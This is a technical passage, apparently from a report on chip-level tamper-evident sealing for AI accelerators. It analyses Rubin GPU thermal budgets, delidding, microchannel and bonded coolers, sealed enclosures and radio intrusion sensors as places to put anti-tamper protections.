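The paper uses a thermal model, not measurements of delidded GPUs. Frore takes the equation that sets the 50 K budget and inserts published or assumed figures for Rubin and its own estimates for different cold plates. Frore assumes that every 10 °C of warming doubles leakage and raises switching power, which the transistors use when they change state, by about 2 percent.

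Frore's summary rule is that every 10 °C of cooling raises tokens per watt by 15 percent. The last column of the table applies that rule to each temperature reduction.

| Change in the model | Junction cooler by | Frore's claimed gain | Gain at 15% per 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's lid removed | up to 20 °C | up to 35% | 32% |
| Bare dies with a phase-change TIM, compared with a lid and liquid metal | up to 14 °C | up to 28% | 22% |
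| Frore's cold plate in place of a conventional one | 6 to 12 °C | 10 to 25% | 9 to 18% |

The figures Frore claims are all somewhat higher than its own rule implies. The 14 °C comparison is the relevant one for a Rubin that uses liquid metal.

The temperature figures are plausible. At 2,300 W, a 20 °C difference corresponds to 0.0087 K/W, or about 0.14 cm²·K/W over 16 cm² of silicon. Delidding in Frore's model removes the lid and a graphene TIM beneath it. Tan measured 0.131 cm²·K/W for a graphene pad at 40 psi, and 2 mm of copper would add about 0.05. The total, about 0.18, is more than 0.14, which leaves some allowance for the heat spreading lost when the lid is removed.

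Explaining the gain in tokens requires stronger assumptions. To produce 35 percent more tokens per watt at the same speed, the chip has to use 26 percent less power. Cooling it by 20 °C would cut leakage power by three quarters and switching power by about 4 percent. Those savings add up to 26 percent only if leakage made up about 31 percent of the chip's power before the cooling. Part of the saving could instead come from a lower supply voltage, because cooler GPUs need less voltage to hold their clock speed.

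Measurements are scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Frore shows off LiquidJet Nexus coldplate for Nvidia Vera Rubin* mentions tests by an unnamed server manufacturer, in which Frore's plate made Blackwell GPUs 6 °C cooler and raised token output by 10 percent. That agrees with Frore's rule, but the tests measured the effect of a cold plate rather than of removing the lid. Hartung's delidded desktop processor ran 23 °C cooler and used only about 6 percent less power. It was a different kind of chip and may have run faster because it was cooler, but the gap between 6 and 26 percent is wide enough to justify a test on an accelerator.

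An operator could run such a test without removing a lid, by supplying coolant 10 °C colder, keeping the workload and clock speed the same, and measuring how much the power falls. This would show how much power a cooler chip saves. It would then remain to check only how much delidding lowers the chip's temperature.

Frore sells cold plates, so it benefits if operators believe that cooling determines their profits. Frore Systems' *Burning Cash* (2026), the press release for the paper, urges operators to decide on cooling before they set a data center's budget. The evidence that operators want delidded GPUs also comes from Frore. Tom's Hardware repeats Frore's statement that some large cloud companies are exploring delidded Rubin GPUs, but names none of them. "Exploring" could mean a trial by one or two companies or serious plans for production.

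### Colder coolant or less power instead

Operators can cool a GPU with colder water instead of removing its lid. Rubin accepts coolant at 45 °C, but Chu and colleagues report that most operators installing Blackwell still design for water at 20 to 30 °C. With coolant at 25 °C, the junction would be about 20 °C cooler than at 45 °C. If leakage made up 31 percent of the power at the higher temperature, it would make up only about 10 percent at the lower one. Under Frore's assumptions, removing the lid would then improve tokens per watt by about 13 percent instead of 35 percent.

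Colder coolant may need a chiller, which uses electricity. A chiller's coefficient of performance (COP) is the heat it moves per unit of electricity. Frore calculates that with a conventional cold plate, colder coolant is worthwhile on Rubin only if the COP exceeds about 6.7. At that value, a chiller would use about 340 W to cool a 2,300 W chip. Frore puts the threshold at about 4.1 for its own plate. Delidding doesn't require this extra electricity, so it would be most useful to operators who use warm coolant to avoid chillers.

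An operator can also lower the power limit in software. Nvidia offers two default profiles for Rubin, at 1,800 and 2,300 W. The higher one raises the rack's power by 20 percent but, according to Chu and colleagues, raises performance by much less. They add that several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs below maximum power to get more computation per watt.

The choice between running at 1,800 W and 2,300 W affects whether the chip can be cooled through a tamper layer. Wccftech's *Frore Systems Demos Liquidjet Coldplate With Up To 1950W TDP Cooling* describes a demonstration for Rubin that held the junction at 80.5 °C with coolant at about 40 °C. If it ran at the full 1,950 W, the total thermal resistance was about 0.021 K/W. With coolant at 45 °C and a junction limit of 95 °C, that would leave roughly 2 K for a tamper layer at 2,300 W and nearly 13 K at 1,800 W. A sensor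 plate with its extra TIM joint would add between 6 and 7 K at 1,800 W, which is within the margin, but using it at 2,300 W would require colder coolant.

### The cost of a cracked GPU

Without a lid, uneven pressure from the cooler can crack the silicon bridges between Rubin's two compute dies. If delidding raised output by 35 percent, an operator could lose 26 percent of its GPUs and still produce as much as before. With a 10 percent gain, it could lose 9 percent. These figures ignore labour costs and the warranty, and assume that any GPUs that crack do so before installation.

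Later failures cost more. Rubin's standard rack holds 72 GPUs. If delidding gave each GPU an extra 1 percent chance of failing in a year, about half of all racks would have at least one additional failure that year. A technician might have to replace much more than the broken chip, because each board holds two GPUs and a processor under a single cold plate module. An operator running one training job across many racks would also lose time whenever a failure interrupted the job.

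The cold plate is another obstacle to using bare dies, because it has to reach lower without the lid. Lee, in *Nvidia standardizes Vera Rubin liquid cooling, names four cold plate suppliers*, reports that Nvidia will centralise the purchase of cold plates for Rubin. Manufacturers also fit them earlier than before, right after they assemble the circuit board. A cloud company that wanted bare dies would therefore need to get Nvidia's cooperation, or take apart finished boards and order its own plates.

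Nvidia's control could make sealing easier too. Nvidia could specify one sealed design for Rubin and have a few suppliers build it, whereas the many server vendors that choose their own coolers for AMD's MI355X would each have to adopt one. But if Nvidia agreed to sell delidded GPUs to large customers, those chips would reach the data center without any sensor built into the lid. A rule that relied on such a sensor would have to forbid those sales or require another seal.

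### Microchannel lids and CoWoP

A microchannel lid combines the lid and cold plate, so it would keep the chip covered while shortening the heat path by eliminating TIM2. Removing a good TIM2 joint would reduce the temperature rise by about 3.6 K at 2,300 W, assuming the lid would otherwise have spread the heat over twice the area of the dies. It would also remove the metal on either side of the joint.

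Information about Nvidia's possible use of microchannel lids comes from supply-chain reports. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia weighs microchannel lid cooling in race to tame next-gen GPU power* cites unnamed sources for Nvidia's interest in 2025. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Might Switch Up Cooling Solutions With Next-Gen Rubin Ultra* repeats a social media account's claim that Nvidia was contacting suppliers about microchannel cover plates for Rubin Ultra. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Liquid Cooling Revolution* (2025) describes a "dual-track" strategy, with different cooling for different Rubin configurations.

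The standard Rubin has a microchannel cold plate but apparently no microchannel lid. The cold plate is a separate part clamped onto the lid, with channels 100 µm apart instead of the earlier 150 µm. TrendForce still listed the heat spreader and cold plates as separate parts in August 2026. Some rumours are hard to interpret because "microchannel" cooling may refer to the lid or the cold plate.

Sealing the combined part would have the same thermal advantage as wrapping a cold plate in a mesh, and would leave the same gaps at the coolant ports. A chip maker also could not replace the cooler without breaking the seal.

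CoWoP (chip-on-wafer-on-platform) would move packaging away from lids again, since the design doesn't need one. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explores CoWoP* describes how it removes the package substrate and attaches the interposer directly to the main circuit board, which shortens the electrical connections.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA Considering CoWoP (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Platform PCB) Package Starting With Rubin GR150 GPUs* (2025) relies on a leaked roadmap, according to which Nvidia began in July 2025 with a test unit 110 mm square that carried dummy chips. The roadmap lists tests of the structure, cooling and data links with working Blackwell chips for August, and tests with Rubin chips for 2026. These are plans, and they do not show that the tests succeeded or that Nvidia will sell the design. Chu and colleagues describe Rubin as still having a conventional substrate and a lid.

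CoWoP would leave no lid to hold a seal's sensor and no substrate to carry the sensor's wires, so the company that assembles the board would have to build the sensor into the board or the cooler. The board would also have to stay flat enough for the interposer's fine connections, and any holes or fittings for a tamper cover would make that harder.

### What a lid offers a seal

The lid's rim is a good place for sensors because heat from the dies flows mainly through the middle of the lid into the cold plate, so even a polymer film at the rim would not impede cooling. A fine conductor in the adhesive could break when someone lifts the lid, and wires in the substrate could connect it to a detector. This is inferred from the lid's position and has not been shown in a tested device. The sensor would still have to work beside a package that is hot and moves slightly.

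Movement between the lid and substrate could cause false alarms. A sensor might measure the gap between them by its capacitance, which is inversely proportional to the gap's width. If warpage widened a 100 µm gap by 10 µm, the capacitance would fall by about 9 percent. The alarm threshold would have to allow for that, so an attacker could also widen the gap by 10 µm without triggering the alarm. A conductor that breaks when the lid is lifted is less sensitive to small movements, but an attacker who found its ends could try to bridge them before cutting the adhesive.

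Sensors at the rim would also miss an attacker who cuts through the lid. After removing the cold plate, the attacker could use ordinary machine tools to mill a window in the soft copper above a compute die, leaving the edge untouched. If the chip later ran at full power, the region under the window would overheat, and Rubin's tens or hundreds of temperature sensors might reveal the hole, but an attacker who only wanted the secret key would not need to run the chip again.

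To detect milling, the sensor lines have to cover the area above the dies. This is easier with a lid than with a bare die, because a lid already has TIM on both sides. The separate sensor plate discussed earlier would add a second joint, with a temperature drop of 7.2 K at 2,300 W. A manufacturer could instead deposit the lines and their insulation on the lid, which would add no joint. With 1 µm of silicon dioxide on either side of the lines, the temperature drop across the film would be about 2.1 K on the underside of the lid, directly above the dies, and about half that on the upper surface if the lid had spread the heat over twice the area.

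The temperature rise added by the film would fit within the roughly 2 K of headroom at full power in Frore's demonstration, though with almost no margin on the underside. Oxide expands far less than copper, so repeated heating in ordinary use might also crack the film. Liquid metal that seeped through a crack could connect neighbouring lines and set off the alarm. The gold plating might have to go over the film, where it would protect the copper but could not seal every defect in the oxide.

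Putting the sensor in the lid instead of the cold plate would let technicians remove the cold plate and renew the TIM2 without breaking the seal. It would also let the manufacturer test each lid before attaching it to an expensive set of dies, and discard faulty lids cheaply. Jentech is currently the only supplier of Rubin's heat spreaders, so inspectors would have one company to watch for lid production. They would also need to watch the plant that attaches the lid and connects its sensor.

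## Coolant channels in the silicon, tested by TSMC and Microsoft

Even a microchannel lid leaves one layer of TIM between the silicon and the coolant. TSMC and Microsoft have tested coolers without that layer, in which the coolant flows over the silicon itself. Both companies presented results in May 2026 at ECTC, an electronics packaging conference, and *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The research institutes imec and A*STAR are working on the same idea, and ECTC's *2026 Conference Program & Exhibitor Listings* (2026) includes their papers on water jets that strike shaped silicon and on coolant that boils inside a stack of chips.

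### Three coolers on one test package

TSMC's test package resembles a large AI accelerator. It has four compute dies with built-in heaters and eight HBM stacks, on an organic interposer 3.3 times as large as the biggest die a factory can print. TSMC cooled three versions of it with pure water that entered at 40 °C. In the first, a conventional cold plate pressed on a lid, and in the second, it pressed directly on the dies. In the third, TSMC formed tiny silicon posts, called micropillars, on the backs of the compute dies, and the water flowed between the posts.

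| Water per minute | Cold plate on a lid | Cold plate on bare dies | Micropillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 1.9 kW | 2.5 kW | – |
| 2 litres | 2.3 kW | 3.0 kW | 3.0 kW |
| 4 litres | (2.6 kW) | (3.3 kW) | 4.0 kW |
| 8 litres | (2.7 kW) | (3.5 kW) | 5.3 kW |

*Heat removed. Figures in brackets are estimates from the model described below, not TSMC's measurements.*

Removing the lid let the package give off about 30 percent more heat. If TSMC allowed the silicon to reach 95 °C, a 2,300 W package would run about 13 °C cooler without its lid. That is close to the 14 °C difference in Frore's comparison between bare dies and dies with a lid and liquid metal, and TSMC, unlike Frore, does not sell cold plates.

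The heaters cover roughly half the interposer, or about 14 cm², so at 5.3 kW the heat flux is about 375 W/cm², six times the average for a B200. Real chips would do less well, because they have hot spots and TSMC spread the heat evenly. The test also used pure water, which carries heat better than the mixture of water and glycol in Rubin servers. The flow was modest, though, at eight litres a minute for 5.3 kW. That is about 1.5 litres a minute per kilowatt, the same as AMD recommends for its MI355X.

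TSMC had shown a similar cooler a year earlier. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Novel Assembly Approaches For 3D Device Stacks*, it removed more than 3 kW using 10 litres of 40 °C water a minute.

### Why more water stops helping

Raising the flow lowers only part of the thermal resistance. Water flowing at 1 litre a minute absorbs about 69 W for each kelvin it warms. At that flow and 1.9 kW, the water leaves the lidded package about 28 K hotter than it entered. At 2 litres a minute and 2.3 kW, it warms by only 17 K. Faster water also removes heat from the channel walls more effectively, but the resistance of the silicon, the TIM and any lid does not depend on the flow.

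*Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink* (2025) found that in a microchannel cooler for silicon carbide chips, the thermal resistance of the solid layers stayed roughly constant as the coolant flow rose, while the rest of the resistance fell.

Ahmad and colleagues report that the cooling performance of both of TSMC's cold plate versions levels off above 4 litres a minute because of the TIM. The estimates in the table assume that one part of the thermal resistance is fixed, that the rest halves when the flow doubles, and that TSMC held every version to the same maximum temperature. Fitted to the measurements at 1 and 2 litres a minute, this model puts about four fifths of the resistance at 2 litres a minute in the fixed part, so even unlimited flow could not take the lidded package beyond about 2.9 kW or the lidless one beyond about 3.75 kW.

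The micropillar version has no thermal interface material (TIM) above its compute dies, so its cooling kept improving as the flow increased. Doubling the flow from 4 to 8 litres a minute raised the power it could dissipate by a third, compared with an estimated 6 percent for the other two versions.

Thermal resistance depends on coolant flow, so a single figure for it is valid at only one flow rate. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) uses a single figure for the whole path from incoming coolant to transistor. That figure would have to change if the flow rate in the simulation changed.

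### Microsoft's channels in a working GPU

Microsoft tested its cooling on a real accelerator, the Nvidia GH200, which combines a Hopper-generation GPU with a general-purpose processor. It etched straight channels into the GPU's silicon and ran supercomputing benchmarks. At 1 litre a minute, the thermal resistance between the GPU's transistors and the incoming coolant was 51 to 60 percent lower than with conventional cooling. A GPU that had run 40 K hotter than its coolant would run 16 to 20 K hotter instead.

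The GH200 results correspond to cooling that is better by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5, a smaller gain than Microsoft advertised in 2025. In the company's own account, *AI chips are getting hotter*, Bolgar reports cooling up to three times better than a cold plate and a maximum temperature rise 65 percent lower. The two figures are nearly equivalent, since a 65 percent lower rise corresponds to cooling 2.9 times better. Microsoft did say that its figure would vary with the workload and the chip. Its *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) also claims that the technique can remove more than 1,000 W/cm², but cites other groups' research in support.

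The thermal resistance of the GH200's HBM fell by only 27 to 37 percent, because the memory's heat still passed through TIM and a cold plate. The reduction probably occurred because the GPU beside the memory was cooler.

Microsoft's channels halved the thermal resistance at 1 litre a minute, while TSMC's micropillars did no better at 2 litres a minute than a cold plate on bare dies. The difference in chip power may explain part of this gap. If Microsoft's GPU used about 700 W, like an H100, it had about twice as much coolant per kilowatt as TSMC's 3 kW package. The channels also differ in shape, and the two companies probably compared their designs with different cold plates.

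Clogging is a worry because the channels are about as wide as a human hair. Over six months, Microsoft recorded nine possible clogging events in about 4,370 observations, or 0.2 percent. They became less frequent with time, which suggests that most occurred soon after installation. Ahmad and colleagues do not explain what counts as an observation, so it is unclear whether 0.2 percent is low. If each observation was a daily reading of one cooler, Microsoft was monitoring about 24 coolers, and nine events among them in six months would be far too high a rate for a rack of 72 GPUs.

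Microsoft found no measurable erosion of the silicon after six months. The GH200 completed three weeks of repeated benchmarks and then ran continuously for a week at stable power. Four weeks is a short test, since GPUs generally run for two to five years before they need repair. Microsoft is still measuring failure rates across a cluster.

### Can someone etch a finished package?

Ahmad and colleagues do not say whether Microsoft etched the GPU before or after Nvidia packaged it. Microsoft probably started with a finished module, because the GH200 is a commercial product, only the GPU received channels, and Microsoft had etched a finished processor before.

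In that earlier project, Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology used an ordinary Intel Core i7-8700K. Tom's Hardware's *Microfluidic Cooling on Overclocked Intel i7-8700K Drops Thermal Resistance 44%* describes the steps:

1. The researchers removed the lid and the TIM.
2. They set the processor in a silicon wafer with a cavity shaped to fit the capacitors on the package.
3. They coated the die with a light-sensitive film and etched tiny pins into its back.
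4. They took the processor out of the wafer and mounted it in a motherboard.
5. They glued on a silicon cap with two ports, then a 3D-printed part that brought water in and out.

The processor still worked, and ran at up to 215 W instead of its rated 95 W. Over a die of 149 mm², that is about 144 W/cm², the same heat flux as in the 2,300 W accelerator example. According to the paper's abstract, on Semiconductor Engineering's *Monolithic Microfluidic Cooling On A Functional CPU Running Real World Benchmarks*, thermal resistance was up to 44.4 percent lower than with a cold plate, at less than a third of the coolant flow per watt. Georgia Tech had also etched coolant channels into finished reconfigurable chips from Altera, according to Electronic Design's *Researchers Move Liquid Cooling Against FPGA Chips*.

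TSMC formed the micropillars on a partly finished package, after mounting the dies on the interposer, and had to avoid damaging the structure underneath. A commercial version would probably also come from the factory, since Bolgar mentions that Microsoft was developing a way to add the etching to chip manufacture.

Neither Microsoft nor Georgia Tech made the desktop processor, so the test showed that outsiders with access to a university cleanroom can remove silicon from the back of a finished chip and leave it working under heavy load. An attacker could use similar equipment to thin a die before probing it. A customer who etched channels purely for better cooling would also cut through any sensor film that the chip maker had deposited on the back. To keep the film intact, the chip maker would have to forbid etching or supply the channels itself.

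### HP's silicon cold plate and a jet of refrigerant

HP leaves the GPU's silicon whole and bonds a silicon cold plate with fine channels to it. HP makes the plate with the process it developed for inkjet printheads. The chip and the plate expand at nearly the same rate, so the joint between them can be thinner than one between silicon and copper. HP (2023) planned a thin metal joint with a thermal resistance below 0.003 K/W and a total resistance of about 0.01 K/W from chip to coolant, at a coolant flow of less than 3 litres a minute.

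*Embedded Microfluidic Cooling for Nextgen High-Power Server Architectures* (Cumbie, 2025) reports the project's progress to ARPA-E, the American energy research agency that set the 0.01 K/W target. Three Nvidia employees were on the team. HP had run the cooler repeatedly in a live server with a Hopper GPU, but Cumbie does not give the resistance HP measured. The next milestone was to demonstrate 0.01 K/W on a Blackwell GPU. The plate fits in the space of a copper one and works with existing pipes, but the coolant needs filters that stop 25 µm particles and perhaps a second filter for 5 µm particles.

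At 2,300 W, a cooler that met the target would use 23 K of the 50 K budget. The die's own silicon would use about 8 K more, leaving roughly 19 K for hot spots and any tamper layer.

HP's joint does make cooling less effective. TSMC compared channels in the chip's own silicon with channels in a separate piece joined to the chip with oxide or liquid metal. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Exploring On-Chip, Semiconductor-Integrated Watercooling* reports that channels in the chip itself worked best by far, removing up to 2.6 kW of heat.

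*Direct on Die Two Phase Cooling Approach for High Power GPUs*, which Akshith Narayanan presented for the cooling company Accelsius, describes tests of R515B, a refrigerant that boils as it cools the chip. The refrigerant strikes a heated test die directly, without TIM or a cold plate. The die had the area of a B200's silicon and gave off up to 4 kW, more than 250 W/cm². The team tested a flat die and one with metal fins that simulated a bonded heat sink. According to the paper, the cooler would work with building water at 50 to 55 °C. The refrigerant doesn't conduct electricity, so a leak would not short-circuit the server as water might.

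*A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (2026) finds that manufacturers have not widely adopted microchannel cooling because of problems with packaging, reliability, maintenance and cost. TrendForce's *TSMC Eyes Chip-Level Microchannel Cooling* reports that TSMC has put the technology on its research roadmap, but that a small mistake in forming the channels could ruin an expensive chip. TSMC's James Chen expects channels in the lid to come first. He also showed a projection of package power rising from about 600 to 4,100 W.

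### Where a sensor could still go

None of these experiments tested resistance to tampering, such as removing a cooler unnoticed or reading a key from the chip underneath, so any conclusion about sealing has to be inferred from the designs.

In the TSMC, Microsoft and Accelsius designs, the coolant flows where a separate tamper layer would go. Putting a sensor plate there would bring back a TIM joint, and at 375 W/cm² even a good joint would add about 19 K of temperature rise. The plate would also keep the coolant away from the silicon, which defeats the purpose of the design.

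The chip maker could instead bury the sensor lines in the silicon below the channels, as Kobe University buried copper in its small test chip. Bolgar explains that the channels have to be deep enough to carry the coolant without clogging but shallow enough not to weaken the die. Burying the lines would be harder because they would have to fit in the silicon that remains. A film on the channel walls would avoid that problem, but it would have to follow the shape of every pillar or channel and survive years of flowing coolant. If water reached the lines through a crack in their insulation, it could corrode them or set off a false alarm.

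A mesh could also go on the cap that closes the channels. As with a mesh around a cold plate, ordinary polyimide would work, but the ports would remain open. A drill could not follow channels as narrow as a hair, but the ports are wider, and on the desktop processor they opened above the die. A designer could move the ports past the edge of the compute dies so that a tool pushed straight in would not hit any transistors.

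The etched surface might hinder an attacker. A laser probe needs a clear path through the back of the die, and the pillars would scatter the light. The attacker would probably have to grind them flat first, with little silicon underneath to allow for error. But the channels have already removed some of the silicon between the attacker and the transistors.

HP's design has more room for a sensor. Its silicon cold plate could carry the sensor lines on its own underside, without the second joint that a separate sensor plate needs. The lines and their oxide films would add about 2 K at 2,300 W, the same as on a bare die and well within the 19 K. Inkjet printheads already combine wiring and fluid channels in silicon, so making such a plate is plausible, though HP has not proposed it. The lines would still need to connect to a detector on the package or board.

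### A bonded cooler as a seal

A cooler that nobody could remove without breaking the chip would be a kind of seal, even without a sensor. How well it worked would depend on the bond between the cooler and the chip.

TSMC's 2026 package relies on a sealant to keep the water in. The package warps, so TSMC had to develop new materials for the sealant. The package passed a standard moisture test and showed no leaks in a helium test. But a sealant flexible enough to move with the package may also be soft enough to cut with a blade, like the adhesive around a lid.

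A metal joint like the one HP planned is stronger, but heat might loosen it, as it loosens the indium under a desktop processor's lid. This would depend on the metal's melting point, which HP has not given.

Fusion bonding would be the hardest to undo. It joins two very flat surfaces without glue or solder, so an attacker has no joining layer to melt or cut. Nenni (2025), in *Breaking the Thermal Wall*, reports that TSMC attached its 2025 cooler this way. His thermal figures need caution, because at the thermal resistance he gives, 2.6 kW would raise the temperature by 143 K, not the 63 K he reports. An attacker could still reach a secret key by grinding away a fused cooler. They would then have to fit a new cooler to keep using the accelerator, and copy the original bond to hide the work from an inspector.

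Loss of pressure might reveal that someone had opened the cooler, but a water loop also loses pressure whenever a technician disconnects it. An alarm that erased keys at low pressure would destroy chips during routine service. An inspector could repeat TSMC's helium test on a suspect chip, but the test would detect only a bad seal, so it would miss an attacker who had resealed the package properly.

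Refrigerant suits a pressure alarm better. At room temperature, R515B's vapour pressure is about five times atmospheric pressure, even when the machine is off. If each module kept its own refrigerant, a battery-powered sensor could detect someone opening the module during shipping or storage. The pressure roughly triples between 20 and 60 °C, so the detector would also have to measure temperature. A well-equipped attacker might avoid the alarm by working inside a chamber at the same pressure. Accelsius did not test a separate sealed circuit for each chip. Each circuit would need its own condenser to transfer heat to the building's water.

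If a channel clogs and flushing doesn't clear it, the operator might have to replace the whole accelerator, as with a cold plate sealed to its module. Microsoft's clogging data are therefore relevant to sealing the chip as well as cooling it. An operator would want evidence from many chips over several years before agreeing to a cooler that nobody could remove.

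## Enclosures that surround the cold plate, as proposed for flexHEG

An operator who won't accept a cooler bonded permanently to the chip could keep the usual cold plate and put a sealed box around both. Petrie and Aarne consider such a box for their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). Because no sealing layer separates the chip from the cold plate, the box can use an ordinary polymer mesh, provided the heat can get through the wall some other way.

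The enclosure could hold one chip, a circuit board, a compute tray or a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, because they don't have to fit a particular accelerator so closely. But an attacker who defeats one large enclosure reaches many GPUs.

The flexHEG proposal sets no numerical limit on how much the enclosure may impair cooling. Ideally, the enclosure would work with both air and liquid cooling and not raise thermal resistance significantly. The proposal's rough guess is that developers might tolerate 1 to 2 percent of extra cost in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level support. Traders in China charged about $52,000 per B200, server included, which comes to about $208,000 for four GPUs. An enclosure for them could then cost $2,000 to $4,000 typically, about $10,000 under regulation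 and about $42,000 with high-level support. Buyers elsewhere probably pay less for the GPUs, which would lower these amounts.

### Why air needs too large an opening

For air-cooled servers, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metallised foam. The foam would leave no straight path into the enclosure, and a radio sensor would check that nobody had changed its shape.

However, air carries little heat. Four Rubin GPUs give off up to 9,200 W. If the air warmed by 20 K, the enclosure would need about 0.4 cubic metres of air per second. The front of a standard tray is about 45 cm wide and 4.4 cm high, so the air would have to move at 20 metres per second even without foam. Foam is therefore better suited to taller servers with less powerful chips.

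### Coolant pipes through the wall

Water needs far less space. If it warms by 10 K, the flow for the same four GPUs is:

9,200 W ÷ (4,180 J/kg·K × 10 K) ≈ 0.22 kg/s, or about 13 litres a minute

At 2 metres per second, this flow fits through a pipe with a bore of about 12 mm. Rubin's mixture of water and glycol holds slightly less heat than water, and the tray contains other components. Each of its two main boards, with two GPUs and a processor, draws around 4,800 W, according to Chu and colleagues. Allowing for these differences adds only about a millimetre to the bore.

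The plumbing in Rubin's tray already suits a sealed enclosure. Coolant enters through one quick disconnect at the back, a manifold distributes it to the modules, and it leaves through a second quick disconnect. If the tray is 80 cm deep, the two openings take up less than 0.03 percent of its surface. The tray also has no fans. In the earlier Blackwell trays, liquid removed only about 85 percent of the heat. Their two main boards drew about 3,000 W each, so air had to remove about 900 W, and a sealed version would need vents as well as pipes.

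A 12 mm opening is still wide enough for a drill or a small camera. An intruder's tool would first enter the plumbing, which leads through the manifold and smaller connectors to cold plate channels only 0.1 mm apart. To reach the electronics, the intruder would have to cut through the metal somewhere along this path. A designer could put a mesh around the internal pipes, or bend the pipe just inside the wall so that a rigid tool could not follow it.

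Petrie and Aarne also suggest a defensive layer that lets liquid through, such as a grille with 1 mm holes. The grille would need 144 holes to match the cross-sectional area of the pipe. Small holes resist the flow more and collect debris, so the grille would have to be cleanable from outside.

An enclosure around the tray needs openings for more than coolant. The front of the tray has slots for solid-state drives and eight sockets for network cables, and the back has connectors for power and for the links between GPUs. Customers also fit some of their own modules, which other parties might not want inside a sealed boundary. A designer could instead seal each main board separately, since each has a single cold plate module with its own connectors. The board would then have to encrypt the data it sends to the network cards outside.

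### A closed loop and a heat exchanger

In Petrie and Aarne's remaining option, no coolant passes through the enclosure wall. Liquid circulates in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfers its heat to the building's coolant through a heat exchanger in the wall. The two liquids flow on opposite sides of thin metal plates, and the inner loop has to be warmer than the outer one for heat to pass outward through the plates.

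A typical plate exchanger transfers about 4,000 W per square metre for each kelvin of temperature difference. With half a square metre of plate and equal flows on both sides, the inner loop for four Rubin GPUs running at 2,300 W each would be about 4.6 K warmer than the outer one. That is less than the 7.2 K a sensor plate's extra joint would add at that power, but more than the roughly 2 K for a film on the die. An operator with no margin would have to supply coolant at about 40 °C instead of 45 °C, or limit each GPU to about 2,090 W. At Rubin's 1,800 W setting, the difference would be 3.6 K, well within the roughly 13 K of headroom in Frore's demonstration.

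Doubling the plate area would halve the temperature difference, but half a square metre of plate already takes up about a litre, which is hard to find in a crowded tray. A rack has more room, and many liquid-cooled data centers already have an exchanger between the racks' coolant and the building's water. If a designer moved that exchanger into the wall of a rack-sized enclosure, the seal might add almost nothing to the chip's temperature.

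The inner loop also needs a pump. At this flow the pump would use perhaps 60 W, less than 1 percent of the heat it moves, but it can wear out where nobody can reach it. A closed loop does make a pressure alarm more practical. Technicians never disconnect the inner loop, so a sudden loss of pressure would mean either an intrusion or a leak. The two would be hard to distinguish, so a response that destroyed the chips after an intrusion would also destroy them after a leak.

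### Detecting intrusion by radio

A radio sensor could monitor an entire tray without a mesh around it. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (*Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021) put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a new object changes the signal. The sensor compares each measurement with one taken when the case was intact, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

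To imitate an attack, the researchers had a robot lower metal needles through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the sensor reliably detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were at least 16 mm inside. The researchers then tested a working Dell server for ten days while its processors alternated between idle and full load. Before the attacks, the system discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal use. It then detected a 1 mm thick needle inserted 40 mm deep at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, without a false alarm. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

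These results are somewhat less impressive than they look. The researchers set the threshold so that no normal measurement in the test would exceed it, which guaranteed no false alarms. They also left out almost a third of the 170 positions the needle could reach, mostly because the antennas covered them poorly. If the sensor had missed the needle at all of those positions, its detection rate would have been about two thirds. More antennas could improve coverage.

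The sensor is also weak near the walls. In the empty box, the signal barely changed until the needle was about 10 mm inside. A tray 44 mm high would have a zone like this at the top and bottom, together taking up almost half its height. The cold plates would shield part of the remaining space from the sensor.

Fans caused the greatest difficulty. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues used a desktop computer, a 0.3 mm needle and a much narrower range of frequencies. The case contained a panel of 64 small reflectors that software could switch to change the path of the radio waves.

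| Reflectors | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random settings | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random settings | On | Raised for the fan | 0% | 77% |
| Settings tuned to suppress the fan's effect | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Settings tuned to suppress the fan's effect | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 23% |

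Tuning the reflectors almost cancelled the effect of the fan, but a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent would still be far too high, because a sensor measuring once a second would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. The reflectors also help against an attacker who transmits a signal to cancel the needle's effect, because the attacker does not know the reflectors' current settings.

Neither team tested liquid cooling. A Rubin tray would avoid the problem of fans, but coolant may cause interference too. Water affects radio waves strongly, and its permittivity, which governs much of this effect, falls by 4 to 5 percent when the water warms by 10 K. Metal pipes would keep most of the waves away from the coolant, but with plastic hoses, a bubble or a change in temperature might look like tampering.

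Temperature affected the radio signal even in the air-cooled server, where the signal followed the computing load and the processors' temperature varied by more than 20 °C. The test did not include the cold, humidity or shocks of shipping, which would matter if the factory sealed the tray and recorded the reference.

The prototype was also slow. It averaged ten measurements, each taking about a quarter of a second, so detection could take 2.5 seconds. An attacker might do a lot in that time, although Staat and colleagues expect that further engineering could shorten it.

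### How often technicians would open a tray

Fixing a coolant leak or replacing aged thermal interface material, a failed GPU or failed memory may mean opening the enclosure. This is probably the strongest objection to sealing so much hardware together.

The usual baseline is Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model. As Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts, that training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs:

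419 ÷ (16,384 × 54/365 years) ≈ 0.17 interruptions per GPU per year

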